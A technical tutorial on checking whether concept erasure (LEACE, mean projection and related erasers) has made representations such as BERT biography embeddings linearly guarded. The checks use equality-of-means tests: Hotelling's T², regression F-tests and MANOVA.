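# Testing for linear guardedness by comparing class means

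## What linear guardedness is and why it means equal class means

Linear guardedness is a property of representations, the vectors of numbers that machine-learning models compute from their inputs. A representation linearly guards a concept, such as gender, when no linear predictor can use it to predict the concept better than a constant guess does. The idea comes from concept erasure, a family of methods that edit representations to remove one attribute while changing the rest as little as possible. Engineers erase concepts to stop a classifier from relying on gender or race, and interpretability researchers do it to see how a model behaves without a given piece of information. Both usually check that the erasure worked by training a classifier on the edited representations and seeing whether it fails. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a representation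 linearly guards a concept exactly when every class of inputs has the same mean representation. This means they can also check erasure with long-established statistical tests for whether two groups share a mean, which don't require a classifier.

### Gender in biography embeddings

A collection of online biographies has become a standard testbed for concept erasure. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gathered 397,340 of them from a public web crawl for *Bias in Bios*. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from professor (the most common) to rapper (the least common), and the pronouns in each text determine a binary gender label for its subject. A text encoder such as BERT turns each biography into a vector x of d = 768 numbers. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, used a version with about 256,000 of these vectors for training and 98,000 for testing.

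The representation is the vector x, and the concept label z is the subject's gender, with z = 1 for women and z = 0 for men. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that 46.3% of the subjects are women and 53.7% are men. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict z from x. It computes a score wᵀx + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a bias, and converts the score into a probability. An eraser is a map r, fitted on labelled biographies, that replaces each x with an edited vector r(x).

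Belrose and colleagues ran their eraser on this example. A logistic-regression probe for gender then did no better than chance. A classifier for profession still reached 77.3% accuracy on the edited vectors, compared with 79.3% on the originals. It identified professions correctly at different rates for women and men, but the typical gap between those rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the edit.

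### The definition

A loss function scores a prediction against the true label, and lower is better. The trivially attainable loss, as Belrose and colleagues call it, is the lowest expected loss that a predictor can reach if it ignores x and outputs the same value for everyone. Cross-entropy, the loss behind logistic regression, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. For the biographies, the best constant predictor gives everyone a 46.3% probability of being a woman. Its average cross-entropy is 0.690, barely below the 0.693 from giving everyone 50%.

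A representation linearly guards z if, for every non-negative convex loss, no linear predictor gets below the trivially attainable loss. A loss is convex in the prediction when the loss at the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all non-negative and convex, but the error rate is not convex because it jumps when a score crosses the decision threshold. The definition therefore covers the losses people minimise when training probes, but not the accuracy they usually report.

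Formally, Belrose and colleagues say that x guards z if no other random vector would give the best linear predictor of z a higher loss. This is equivalent to saying that no linear predictor using x can beat the best constant prediction. A representation made only of zeros allows only constant predictions, and no representation can do worse than that, because a linear predictor can always ignore its input and output a constant.

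Earlier papers used the term in slightly different senses. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) sought a "linear guarding function" that removes the linear dependence between vectors and labels. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) required that no linear classifier be significantly more accurate than one that always predicts the majority class. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) measured how much a family of classifiers can reduce cross-entropy below its constant-guess value, and called the representation guarded when that reduction is smaller than some ε. For linear classifiers and arbitrarily small ε, this is the 2023 definition restricted to cross-entropy. The paper also distinguished guardedness in the population from guardedness on a finite dataset,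 and left guarantees for the finite case to future work.

### Equal means leave only constant predictors

μ₁ is the mean representation of women, μ₀ is that of men, and μ is that of everyone. The first half of the theorem is that if the class means are equal, no linear predictor does better than the best constant predictor. The proof uses the fact that the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average input (Jensen's inequality).

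Take any linear predictor b + Wx and any convex loss L. Within one class, Jensen's inequality puts the average loss at or above the loss of the average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction over a class is simply its prediction at the class mean. Writing μ(z) for the mean of class z, this gives

E(L(b + Wx, z)) ≥ E(L(b + Wμ(z), z)).

If every class mean equals μ, the right-hand side becomes E(L(b + Wμ, z)), the loss of a predictor that outputs the constant b + Wμ for every input. No constant predictor can have a loss below the trivially attainable loss, so the original predictor can't either.

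Replacing every biography's vector with the mean vector of its class never increases the expected loss of a linear predictor. If the class means are equal, every biography then has the same vector, so the vectors can't help the predictor tell the classes apart. This argument holds for distributions of any shape, any number of classes and any dimension, as long as the means exist.

### Guardedness forces the means to be equal

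The converse assumes that constants are optimal for every convex loss, but its proof uses only cross-entropy. If a constant predictor is the best linear predictor, the expected loss has zero slope there in every direction, including those that change the weights.

For two classes the calculation takes a line. Let p be the share of women and q(x) the probability that the probe assigns to "woman". The gradient of the expected cross-entropy with respect to the weights is E((q(x) − z)x). At zero weights and the best bias, q(x) equals p for every biography. Since μ = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, the gradient there is

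E((p − z)x) = pμ − pμ₁ = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Both classes have members, so p(1 − p) is not zero, and the gradient vanishes only if μ₁ = μ₀.

Belrose and colleagues prove the same for any number of classes. Fix a class i. Let a be the slope of the loss in the predictor's i-th output when the true class is i, and c the slope when it is any other class. Optimality of the bias requires P(i)·a + P(not i)·c = 0. Optimality of the weights requires the same sum to vanish after each term is multiplied by the mean of the inputs it refers to: P(i)·a·μᵢ + P(not i)·c·μ₋ᵢ = 0, where μ₋ᵢ is the mean of everything outside class i. Solving the first equation for P(i)·a and substituting into the second leaves

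P(not i)·c·(μ₋ᵢ − μᵢ) = 0.

For cross-entropy, c is the predictor's probability for class i. This probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the difference in parentheses must be zero. The same argument applies to every class.

Together, the two halves imply that if linear predictors cannot beat a constant under cross-entropy alone, then the class means are equal and linear predictors cannot beat a constant under any other convex loss either. Cross-entropy works well here because its slope is never zero. The hinge loss can fail to detect a difference in means. If one class is so rare that the other outnumbers it at every point of the space, the best hinge prediction is the constant "majority class", even if the two means are far apart.

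### The first step of a probe

The two-class gradient links a test of means to the more familiar practice of training a probe. Start a logistic-regression probe at zero weights, with its bias already set to match the class frequencies, and let gradient descent take one step. The weights move along μ₁ − μ₀, the line from the average man's biography to the average woman's. For the biographies the factor p(1 − p) is 0.249, close to its maximum of 0.25. (With the bias at some other value and unequal classes, the first gradient also contains a share of the overall mean, which has nothing to do with gender.)

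If the class means are equal, the gradient of the expected loss is zero at the best constant predictor, where the weights are zero and only the bias is fitted. The loss is convex in the weights and bias together, so this point is a global minimum. A test of equal means therefore checks whether any linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.

EleutherAI, the research group where the LEACE work began, describes in a blog post which directions a probe can use when the class means differ. Any linear predictor that beats the best constant predictor must have weights with a positive inner product with μ₁ − μ₀, meaning that it gives women a higher score than men on average. Conversely, under a loss such as cross-entropy, any weight vector with a positive inner product with μ₁ − μ₀ beats the constant when suitably rescaled and given a suitable bias. Half of all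 directions therefore carry some usable signal as soon as the means differ at all. The amount of signal depends on how widely the vectors scatter around their means.

### Zero covariance and equal average scores

Two restatements of the condition recur in the literature. One uses covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their own means. It is positive when the quantities tend to rise together and zero when no linear trend connects them. For a label that takes the values 0 and 1, the vector of covariances between the coordinates of x and the label is

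Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

which is the gradient from the previous section with its sign reversed. Equal means and zero covariance with the label are therefore the same condition. With more classes, one codes the label as a vector of zeros with a single one, and the condition becomes that the whole cross-covariance matrix, with one row per coordinate and one column per class, is zero. Akbari and colleagues take the sum of the squared entries of this matrix as a measure of linear dependence. For the single 0-or-1 gender label, that is the squared length of the mean difference times a constant.

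In the other restatement, Belrose and colleagues show that the class means are equal if and only if every linear predictor has the same average output in every class, which the fairness literature calls statistical parity. If the class means are equal, the average outputs are too, because averaging commutes with linear maps. Conversely, each coordinate of x is itself the output of a linear predictor, so if every linear predictor has the same average in every class, every coordinate does too. An auditor may find this version the easiest to explain, because it means that no weighted sum of the 768 numbers is higher on average for women than for men. The spread of these sums may still differ between the groups, which is why *MANCE* (2026) follows LEACE with a separate step for differences in covariance.

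### Erasers that remove the mean difference

The theorem also explains why some erasers work in one step and others need several. *Null It Out* uses iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier for the concept, deletes the direction of its weights from every vector, and repeats. A classifier's weights rarely point exactly along the mean difference, and deleting any other direction leaves part of that difference in place, so a new classifier can usually still recover the label after one round. Haghighatkhah and colleagues say the method generally takes 10 to 15 rounds.

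Their alternative, mean projection, deletes the mean difference itself. Writing δ for μ₁ − μ₀, the edited vector is

r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀx) / (δᵀδ).

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, deletes the same difference but chooses how to do it so that the vectors move as little as possible. It uses the covariance matrix Σ, the d-by-d table of covariances between the coordinates of x. The general formula is r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ). Here W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and P projects onto the directions in which the whitened data covary with the label. For two classes and an invertible Σ this reduces to

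r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Both maps make the class means equal. In each map, the fraction multiplying δ changes by exactly 1 from one class mean to the other, so the difference between the mapped means is δ − δ = 0.

Belrose and colleagues give a four-point example in which mean projection and LEACE produce different results. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) carry one label, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) carry the other. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only in the second coordinate. Mean projection sets that coordinate to zero, with an average squared displacement of 2. LEACE uses the correlation between the coordinates and replaces the second with a copy of the first. This also brings both class means to (0, 0), but the average squared displacement is only 1. The two formulas coincide when the data have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix. *MidSteer*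 (2026) shows that, in that setting, erasing a concept by steering a model's activations is a special case of LEACE.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal, which applies a singular value decomposition to the cross-covariance matrix to find the directions of x that covary most with the label, then deletes them. With a two-valued label and centred data, there is only one such direction, δ, and the method is identical to mean projection. Centring matters in practice. Shao and colleagues report that deleting one direction from a set of word vectors left gender as predictable as before, while deleting two reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.2%. A plausible explanation is that, without centring, the first direction mostly reflects the overall mean of the vectors and the second reflects the difference between the genders.

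With k classes, the means can differ in at most k − 1 independent directions. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT by removing 17 dimensions. On the same task, twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the category more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

When checking an erasure, the choice of single-step method matters less than you might expect from their different formulas. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, point out that LEACE and spectral attribute removal delete the same subspace and differ only in where they put the remaining data. They prove that a linear model refitted without regularisation under a strictly convex loss makes the same predictions after either method.

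### The hypothesis to test

In practice δ and Σ are unknown, so an eraser estimates them from its fitting sample and equalises the class means of that sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that guardedness does not automatically carry over to unseen data. The estimated difference points slightly away from the true one, so deleting it leaves a residual mean difference. We can only use a sample to judge whether that residual is zero across the population of all biographies.

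Statisticians phrase such a question as a null hypothesis, a precise claim that the data may contradict. For a fitted eraser r, held fixed, the null hypothesis is

H₀: E(r(x) | z = 1) = E(r(x) | z = 0).

The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the class means are equal, which by the theorem is equivalent to "r(x) linearly guards z". A test computes one number from the sample, the test statistic, which tends to be larger the further apart the means are. The p-value is the probability, if H₀ were true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. The tester rejects H₀ when the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, often 5%, and that level is the chance of rejecting H₀ when the means are equal. A p-value of 0.03 means that equal means would produce a statistic this large in only 3% of samples, not that the means have a 3% chance of being equal.

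Power is the probability that the test rejects H₀ when the means differ. It increases with the size of the difference and the number of biographies, and decreases as the vectors spread out around their class means. Power matters more here than in most uses of testing because the person running the test usually hopes not to reject H₀. A large p-value from a test with little power is almost no evidence of erasure, since the test would probably have given the same result if gender were still present.

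A gap of 0.1 between the women's mean and the men's mean is large in a coordinate that hardly varies but negligible in one that varies a lot. Coordinates that vary together also provide some of the same evidence. A test that weighs all 768 gaps jointly therefore has to account for how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. The covariance matrix contains this information, and for BERT's vectors it has 295,296 distinct entries.

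## Running Hotelling's test when samples outnumber dimensions

In 1931 Harold Hotelling published a way to test all the differences between class means jointly. It generalises the t-test, which compares the means of two groups on one variable, to any number of variables smaller than the sample size.

### The statistic

The test sample contains m₁ women and m₀ men, m biographies in all, and each biography has a vector x of d numbers. Write δ̂ for the women's sample mean minus the men's. To measure the spread within classes, subtract from each vector the sample mean of its own class, multiply the deviations together in pairs, add up the products over all biographies and divide by m − 2. The result is the pooled covariance matrix S. Hotelling's statistic is

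T² = (m₀m₁/m) · δ̂ᵀS⁻¹δ̂.

With a single variable, T² is the square of the ordinary two-sample t statistic. The term δ̂ᵀS⁻¹δ̂ estimates D², where D is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means, measured in units of within-class spread. The factor m₀m₁/m accounts for sample size. Because the sampling covariance of δ̂ is m/(m₀m₁) times the within-class covariance, T² measures the observed gap relative to the gap that sampling error alone would produce.

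T² is also the largest squared t-statistic we can get by choosing d weights, scoring each biography by the weighted sum of its coordinates, and running a t-test on the scores. The weights S⁻¹δ̂, known as Fisher's linear discriminant, give this maximum.

*Tutorial 3* (Nosedal, 2015), a statistics course handout, gives an example in which 32 men and 32 women each took four psychological tests. T² is 97.6, far above the 15.4 needed to reject equal means at the 1% level. The t values for the individual tests are 5.41, 2.00, 7.77 and 0.68, and only two exceed the 1% threshold of 2.65. The largest t value squared is 60.4, so the best weighted combination of the tests separates the groups considerably better than the best single test.

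### The F distribution and its assumptions

To get a p-value from T², we need its distribution when the class means are equal. Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, gives the classical result. It assumes that the vectors in each class follow a multivariate normal distribution, that both classes have the same covariance matrix, that all observations are independent, and that m is greater than d + 1. Then, if the means are equal,

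F = (m − d − 1) / (d(m − 2)) · T²

follows an F distribution with d and m − d − 1 degrees of freedom, exactly and at any sample size.

An F distribution describes the ratio of two independent averages of squared standard normal variables. Here the numerator averages d terms, one for each coordinate of the mean difference after rescaling by the true covariance. The denominator reflects the uncertainty in S and averages m − d − 1 terms, because estimating the two class means uses two of the m degrees of freedom and adjusting for the other d − 1 coordinates uses d − 1 more.

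If the means differ, F follows a noncentral F distribution, which is shifted towards larger values. The size of the shift depends on the noncentrality parameter

λ = (m₀m₁/m) · D²,

with D now the distance in the population. For a given dimension and sample size, power therefore depends on the mean difference only through D. The biographies' test set has about 98,000 members, which makes m₀m₁/m about 24,400. If women and men differed by a D of 0.1, a tenth of a within-class standard deviation along the best direction, λ would be about 244. This would raise the expected T² from about 770 to about 1,020. Under equal means T² has a standard deviation of only about 40, so the test would almost certainly reject.

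Normality matters little when m is far larger than d. By the central limit theorem, T² then approaches a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom whatever the shape of the data, as long as the variances are finite. This argument no longer applies when d is a sizeable fraction of the sample size. Li, Pan and Zhou (2026) studied that case in *When is Hotelling's T² asymptotically F-distributed?*, for one sample tested against a fixed mean, with coordinates that are independent draws from a single distribution or invertible linear mixtures of such draws. If that distribution is symmetric with finite variance, the F approximation becomes accurate as the sample grows, for any dimension below the sample size.

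The F approximation requires thinner tails when the distribution is skewed. For d in a fixed proportion to the sample size n, Li and colleagues prove that the approximation holds if the probability of a value beyond x shrinks faster than x^(−5/2). They also show that it fails for a Pareto distribution, whose long tail lies all on one side, when the tail exponent α is between 2 and 5/2. The variance is finite in this range, but the largest gap between the true distribution of the statistic and the F distribution tends to 1, the worst possible value. The skew shifts the centre of a quantity equivalent to T² by order n^(3−α), while its random fluctuations are of order √n, so the shift outgrows the fluctuations when α is below 5/2.

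An imbalance between the two tails causes the F approximation to fail. Li and colleagues also constructed a distribution with equally heavy tails and an asymmetric middle, and the approximation still holds for it with α slightly below 5/2. Their theorems do not cover the comparison of two classes, so for erasure they are just a guide to what to look for, namely coordinates with rare, very large values on one side only.

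The other two assumptions are harder to ignore, because erasers like LEACE can leave the classes with different covariances, and representations of words from the same sentence are not independent. Both problems call for computing the p-value differently, as a later section describes.

### An example with two dimensions

Take 20 women and 20 men and only two coordinates, each with a within-class variance of 1. The correlation between the coordinates is 0.8, so a biography with a high first coordinate usually has a high second one too. The inverse of S is

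S⁻¹ = (1/0.36) · [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows and 0.36 is 1 − 0.8². The factor m₀m₁/m is 400/40 = 10.

Suppose first that the women's mean exceeds the men's by 0.5 in both coordinates. Then

δ̂ᵀS⁻¹δ̂ = (0.25 + 0.25 − 2 · 0.8 · 0.25)/0.36 = 0.278,

so T² is 2.78 and F is 37/(2 · 38) · 2.78 = 1.35. With 2 and 37 degrees of freedom, the 5% threshold is 3.25 and the p-value is 0.27. The test does not reject.

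Now reverse the sign of the second gap, so that the difference is (0.5, −0.5). The cross term changes sign:

δ̂ᵀS⁻¹δ̂ = (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 · 0.8 · 0.25)/0.36 = 2.5.

T² is 25, F is 12.2 and the p-value is about 0.00009.

The mean difference has the same length in both cases, and separate t-tests on each coordinate give a t of 1.58 in absolute value and a p-value of about 0.12. The cases differ in how much the data vary along the direction of the mean difference. The sum of the two coordinates has a within-class variance of 1 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.6, while their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. In the first case the class means differ by 1 in the sum, which is about half a standard deviation. In the second they differ by 1 in the coordinates' difference, which is about 1.6 standard deviations. A probe that subtracts one coordinate from the other would therefore separate women from men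 quite well in the second case, although neither coordinate does so alone.

The first case also shows why T² needs its own threshold. An analyst who found that the sum is the best score and then ran an ordinary t-test on it would get t² = 2.78 and a p-value of about 0.10 instead of 0.27. The F distribution with d numerator degrees of freedom accounts for the search over all weightings, unlike the ordinary t-test.

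### The test as a least-squares probe

T² has a simple relation to a linear probe trained with squared error. Regress the 0-or-1 gender label on the representation by ordinary least squares, with an intercept, and let R² be the share of the label's variance that the fitted values explain. Then

T²/(m − 2) = R²/(1 − R²).

To derive this, write c for m₀m₁/m. The squared deviations of the label from its mean add up to c. The products of the label's deviations with those of x add up to cδ̂. The total scatter of x around the overall mean is the scatter within classes plus the scatter between them, (m − 2)S + cδ̂δ̂ᵀ. The standard formula for the R² of a regression then gives

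R² = c · δ̂ᵀ[(m − 2)S + cδ̂δ̂ᵀ]⁻¹δ̂.

The matrix in brackets is an invertible matrix plus the outer product of a vector with itself, so the Sherman–Morrison formula gives its inverse. With u = T²/(m − 2), substituting this inverse gives R² = u/(1 + u). Solving for u gives the identity.

In Nosedal's data, regressing group membership on the four tests gives an R² of 0.6115, so T² is 62 · 0.6115/0.3885 = 97.6, which matches the direct calculation. In the two-dimensional example, R² is 0.07 when the gaps have the same sign and 0.40 when they have opposite signs.

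Substituting the identity into the formula for F gives

F = (R²/d) / ((1 − R²)/(m − d − 1)),

which regression software prints as the overall F-test of the model. Hotelling's test is therefore the overall significance test of a least-squares probe, and one regression of the label on the representation is enough to run it. The fitted weights are proportional to S⁻¹δ̂, the same weights that maximise t². A logistic probe's first gradient step goes along the mean difference itself, but least squares also corrects for the correlations between coordinates.

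The regression F-test works with 0/1 labels here because the representation is assumed to be normally distributed. Textbooks instead derive the test from normally distributed errors in the response, which such labels cannot have. R² depends only on the angle between the list of m labels and the space that the d columns of the data span, after centring both. If the vectors are normal and unrelated to gender, that space points in a uniformly random direction, so the angle has the same distribution for any fixed list of labels. Li and colleagues start their proofs from a one-sample version of this geometry, with a column of ones in place of the labels.

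The identity also helps interpret a probe's R². Under equal means and normality, the expected R² on the data used to fit the regression is d/(m − 1), which is about 0.8% for 768 dimensions and 98,000 biographies. A D of 0.1 would raise it to only about 1.0%. The F-test compares R² with the equal-means baseline, so a small positive R² after erasure does not by itself mean that gender information remains.

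### Erasure makes the covariance singular

The formula for T² requires the inverse of S, but after erasure S has no inverse, however many biographies there are. Mean projection removes the direction δ estimated on its fitting sample, so δᵀr(x) = 0 for every edited vector. LEACE instead imposes δᵀΣ⁻¹(r(x) − μ) = 0, also with estimates from the fitting sample. In both cases, the edited vectors vary in only d − 1 of the d dimensions. Their variance along the remaining direction is zero, and computing T² would require dividing by it.

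The remedy is to run the test inside the subspace that the eraser retains. Let r be the dimension of this subspace and U a matrix whose r columns form an orthonormal basis for it. The coordinates y = Uᵀr(x) contain everything in the edited vector except a constant, so the class means of y are equal exactly when those of r(x) are. The covariance of y is invertible, so the formulas apply with r in place of d.

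The rank is known from theory and doesn't have to be estimated from the data. According to *LEACE*, an eraser that multiplies x by a matrix P and adds a constant produces linearly guarded output if and only if P sends every column of the cross-covariance between x and the label to zero. For two classes, these columns all lie along the mean difference, so an eraser that removes nothing else lowers the rank by one. A singular value decomposition of P also supplies the basis. Because P is a projection, its singular values are either 0 or at least 1, which clearly separates the direction to drop from those to keep.

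The representation may have lacked a dimension even before the erasure. Each layer of BERT ends in layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's average from every coordinate, rescales the result, and applies a fixed weight and offset to each coordinate. Undoing the offsets and weights gives 768 numbers that sum to zero. BERT's output vectors therefore vary in only 767 dimensions, and erasing gender leaves 766.

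Inverting S without this step can give a badly wrong answer with no error message. To see this, we can add a third coordinate to the two-dimensional example, with unit variance and no correlation with the first two. Before erasure, its class means differ by 2. The eraser should multiply this coordinate by zero, but rounding in the stored matrix makes it multiply by 10⁻⁷ instead, which is about the precision of 32-bit numbers. The coordinate's mean difference is then 2 · 10⁻⁷ and its variance is 10⁻¹⁴.

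With a gap of (0.5, 0.5) in the first two coordinates, the correct test in the two retained dimensions gives F = 1.35. Inverting the full covariance adds 10 · (2 · 10⁻⁷)²/10⁻¹⁴ = 40 to T², raising it from 2.78 to 42.8. F becomes 13.5 with 3 and 36 degrees of freedom, and the p-value falls below 0.0001. The inversion has magnified the leftover trace of gender back to its original size. Rounding errors in S can also turn the tiny variance negative, and T² can then be negative, which is impossible for a squared distance.

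In a sense, the large F is correct, because the class means of the stored vectors still differ. A probe with weights in the tens of millions could recover gender from the third coordinate. This trace comes from the eraser's arithmetic, and storing the edited vectors as y instead of r(x) removes it from the data as well as from the test result.

Many programs offer a pseudoinverse, which inverts the large eigenvalues of a singular matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gives the correct T² here only if it keeps exactly r eigenvalues. In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is about 6 · 10⁻¹⁵ times the largest, so a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁵ would wrongly keep it. More generally, *Multivariate hypothesis testing using generalized and {2}-inverses* points out that using a generalised inverse in a statistic of this kind does not guarantee a chi-square distribution in large samples. For example, the distribution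 may not be chi-square if the number of inverted directions differs from the true rank. Fixing r from the eraser's construction prevents this mismatch.

When the covariance is singular, *Extremal Probabilistic Problems and Hotelling's T² Test Under Symmetry Condition* treats T² as a limit, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to make the covariance invertible and then shrinking that multiple to zero. The limit always exists, but it is infinite when the means differ along a direction with no within-class variance, such as a coordinate that equals 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. With exact arithmetic, every edited vector satisfies the eraser's constraint, so the sample mean difference lies in the retained subspace. The limit is then finite and equals the T² computed from y.

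For an erased representation, the whole procedure is as follows.

1. Apply the fixed eraser to the m labelled test vectors. (The next section discusses which vectors these should be.)
2. Work out the rank r from the rank before erasure and the number of directions that the eraser deleted, and express the edited vectors in a basis of the retained subspace.
3. Check that m is greater than r + 1.
4. Compute the two class means, their difference and the pooled covariance S in the new coordinates, using 64-bit arithmetic.
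5. Compute T² and multiply it by (m − r − 1)/(r(m − 2)) to get F.
6. Find the p-value from the F distribution with r and m − r − 1 degrees of freedom, and reject equal means if it is below the level chosen beforehand.

### Erasers that delete the same direction

The choice of basis in the second step makes no difference to the result. Replace every vector y by Ay + b, where A is any invertible matrix. The mean difference becomes Aδ̂ and the pooled covariance becomes ASAᵀ, so

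(Aδ̂)ᵀ(ASAᵀ)⁻¹(Aδ̂) = δ̂ᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹S⁻¹A⁻¹Aδ̂ = δ̂ᵀS⁻¹δ̂.

T² is unchanged. Rescaling coordinates, rotating them or whitening them beforehand has no effect on the p-value.

If two projections P and Q delete the same direction, their edited representations have the same T² in their retained subspaces. For any x, the difference between x and Px lies along the deleted direction, and Q sends that difference to zero, so QPx = Qx. Likewise, PQx = Px. The two edited representations are therefore related by an invertible linear map between the retained subspaces, which leaves T² unchanged. Holstege and colleagues use the same relation to prove their result about refitted linear models.

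Mean projection and LEACE, fitted on the same data, are such a pair, so they give identical p-values on any test sample. In the four-point example of the previous section, mean projection moves a point to (x₁, 0), and LEACE moves it to (x₁, x₁). Each retained subspace is a line, and position along the second line is √2 times position along the first, so every t-test gives the same result for both. The same holds for SPLICE, an eraser introduced by Holstege and colleagues, which deletes the same direction but places the remaining data so as to preserve their covariance with a second label, such as profession.

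Hotelling's test gives the same result for all three erasers, so only one of them needs to be tested. The choice between them therefore has to be based on what each eraser does to the rest of the representation. Iterative nullspace projection deletes other directions, so it has to be tested separately.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA) tests whether all k class means are equal by comparing two scatter matrices. The within-class matrix E adds up the products of each vector's deviations from its class mean. The between-class matrix H does the same for the deviations of the class means from the overall mean, weighting each class by its size. If the population means are equal, H should be no larger than expected from sampling error alone.

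The eigenvalues of E⁻¹H measure the separation of the classes along successive directions. At most s = k − 1 of them are nonzero, provided the representation has at least that many dimensions. Calling them ℓ₁ to ℓₛ, the two most common summaries are

Wilks' Λ = the product of 1/(1 + ℓᵢ),
Pillai's V = the sum of ℓᵢ/(1 + ℓᵢ).

When the class sample means are all equal, Λ = 1 and V = 0. For two classes, the only eigenvalue is T²/(m − 2), so by the regression identity Λ = 1 − R² and V = R². Both statistics give the same p-value as Hotelling's test. With more classes, V is the sum of s squared correlations, each between a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates and a weighted sum of the class labels.

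A usual approximation for Pillai's statistic has the same form as the regression F:

F = (V/r) / ((s − V)/(m − r − 1)),

with sr and s(m − r − 1) degrees of freedom. For Wilks' statistic, −(m − 1 − (r + k)/2) · ln Λ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r(k − 1) degrees of freedom. Statisticians often prefer Pillai's V when the classes may have different covariances, because its rate of false rejections usually suffers less. This makes it the safer default after an erasure that has equalised only the means.

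The part-of-speech experiment in *LEACE* shows how large a realistic problem is. It uses 18 tags, such as noun and verb, on words from the English Universal Dependencies collection, and each word piece takes the tag of its word. Erasure deletes 17 directions and leaves r = 750 of BERT's 767 usable dimensions, so the hypothesis of equal means consists of 17 · 750 = 12,750 separate equalities. With 100,000 independent word pieces, the expected V under equal means would be 12,750/99,999, or about 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 17. One MANOVA tests all the equalities at a single error rate, whereas testing the tags in pairs would take 153 Hotelling tests and a correction for multiple testing.

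A rejection does not show which tags still differ. The eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue gives the weighted sum of coordinates that best separates the tags, and comparing each tag's average on that sum usually shows which ones differ.

### Continuous concepts

Some concepts, such as a person's age, are numbers rather than categories, so there are no class means to compare. The covariance version of the condition still makes sense. *LEACE* extends the method to this case, but only for squared error. Under that loss, the best linear predictor of z from x is a constant exactly when every coordinate of x has zero covariance with z. The eraser's formula stays the same.

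The test also extends to numerical concepts such as age. It regresses age on the edited representation, in a basis of the retained subspace, and uses the overall F with r and m − r − 1 degrees of freedom. For a concept made up of q numbers, such as a pair of map coordinates, Pillai's V and its F approximation apply with s = q, as long as q is no larger than r. The F distribution is exact for a single number if the representation is normal and independent of the concept. Zero covariance is weaker than independence, so the spread of the vectors can still change with age. If it does, the p-value needs the same kind of correction as for classes with unequal covariances.

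The restriction to squared error matters. For example, let x be 1 or −1 with equal probability. When x = 1, let z be 1 with probability 2/3 and −2 with probability 1/3. When x = −1, let z be −1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. The mean of z is zero in both cases, so x and z have zero covariance and no linear predictor beats a constant under squared error. Under absolute error, the best constant has an expected loss of 4/3, while predicting z by x itself has an expected loss of 1. So when z is numeric rather than categorical, a representation can pass this test in the population and still help a linear predictor that minimises a different convex loss.

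Cutting a concept such as age into bands and running a MANOVA tests whether the band means are equal, which is different from testing whether age has zero covariance with every coordinate. The covariances can all be zero even though the band means differ, for example if the average vector is the same for the young and the old but different for people in middle age. A linear probe could then predict the band even though a linear regression could not predict age. Which test to use depends on which predictor the erasure is meant to stop.

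## Which data to test on after an eraser has been fitted

Hotelling's test gives very different results on the data used to fit the eraser than on new data. The eraser makes the class means equal in the fitting sample, so the test always passes there. On new data, some difference between the class means remains, and the test will detect it if the sample is large enough.

### Equal means in the fitting sample

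A fitted mean projection or LEACE replaces δ with δ̂ₙ, the women's mean minus the men's mean in the fitting sample. It therefore equalises the class means of the fitting sample exactly, as the ideal formula does for the population. This holds for any data and any labels, even random ones, so on the fitting sample T² and F are zero and the p-value is 1. On new data with equal population means, F would be close to 1, so an F of zero is a sign that someone ran the test on the fitting sample.

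In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to a continuous concept, the spatial extent of galaxies, in 768-dimensional activations. Across the 54,204 galaxies used for fitting, the largest remaining covariance between a coordinate and the concept was 2 · 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. They added a small multiple of the identity matrix to the estimated covariance matrix to stabilise its inverse. This doesn't affect the remaining covariance, because the adjusted matrix appears in both the numerator and the denominator of LEACE's formula and cancels out.

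The in-sample check is still worth running as a test of the code. It can expose a transposed matrix, labels in the wrong order or too little numerical precision.

A linear probe trained on the fitting sample provides no more evidence than the test does. The theorem about equal means holds for any distribution, including the one that gives every fitting vector the same probability. Under cross-entropy, the best probe on that sample therefore has zero weights and gives everyone the same score. Researchers often rate such scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting as half. A constant score has an AUROC of 0.5. He and colleagues found this value in every in-sample check they ran, on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs and on chest X-rays.

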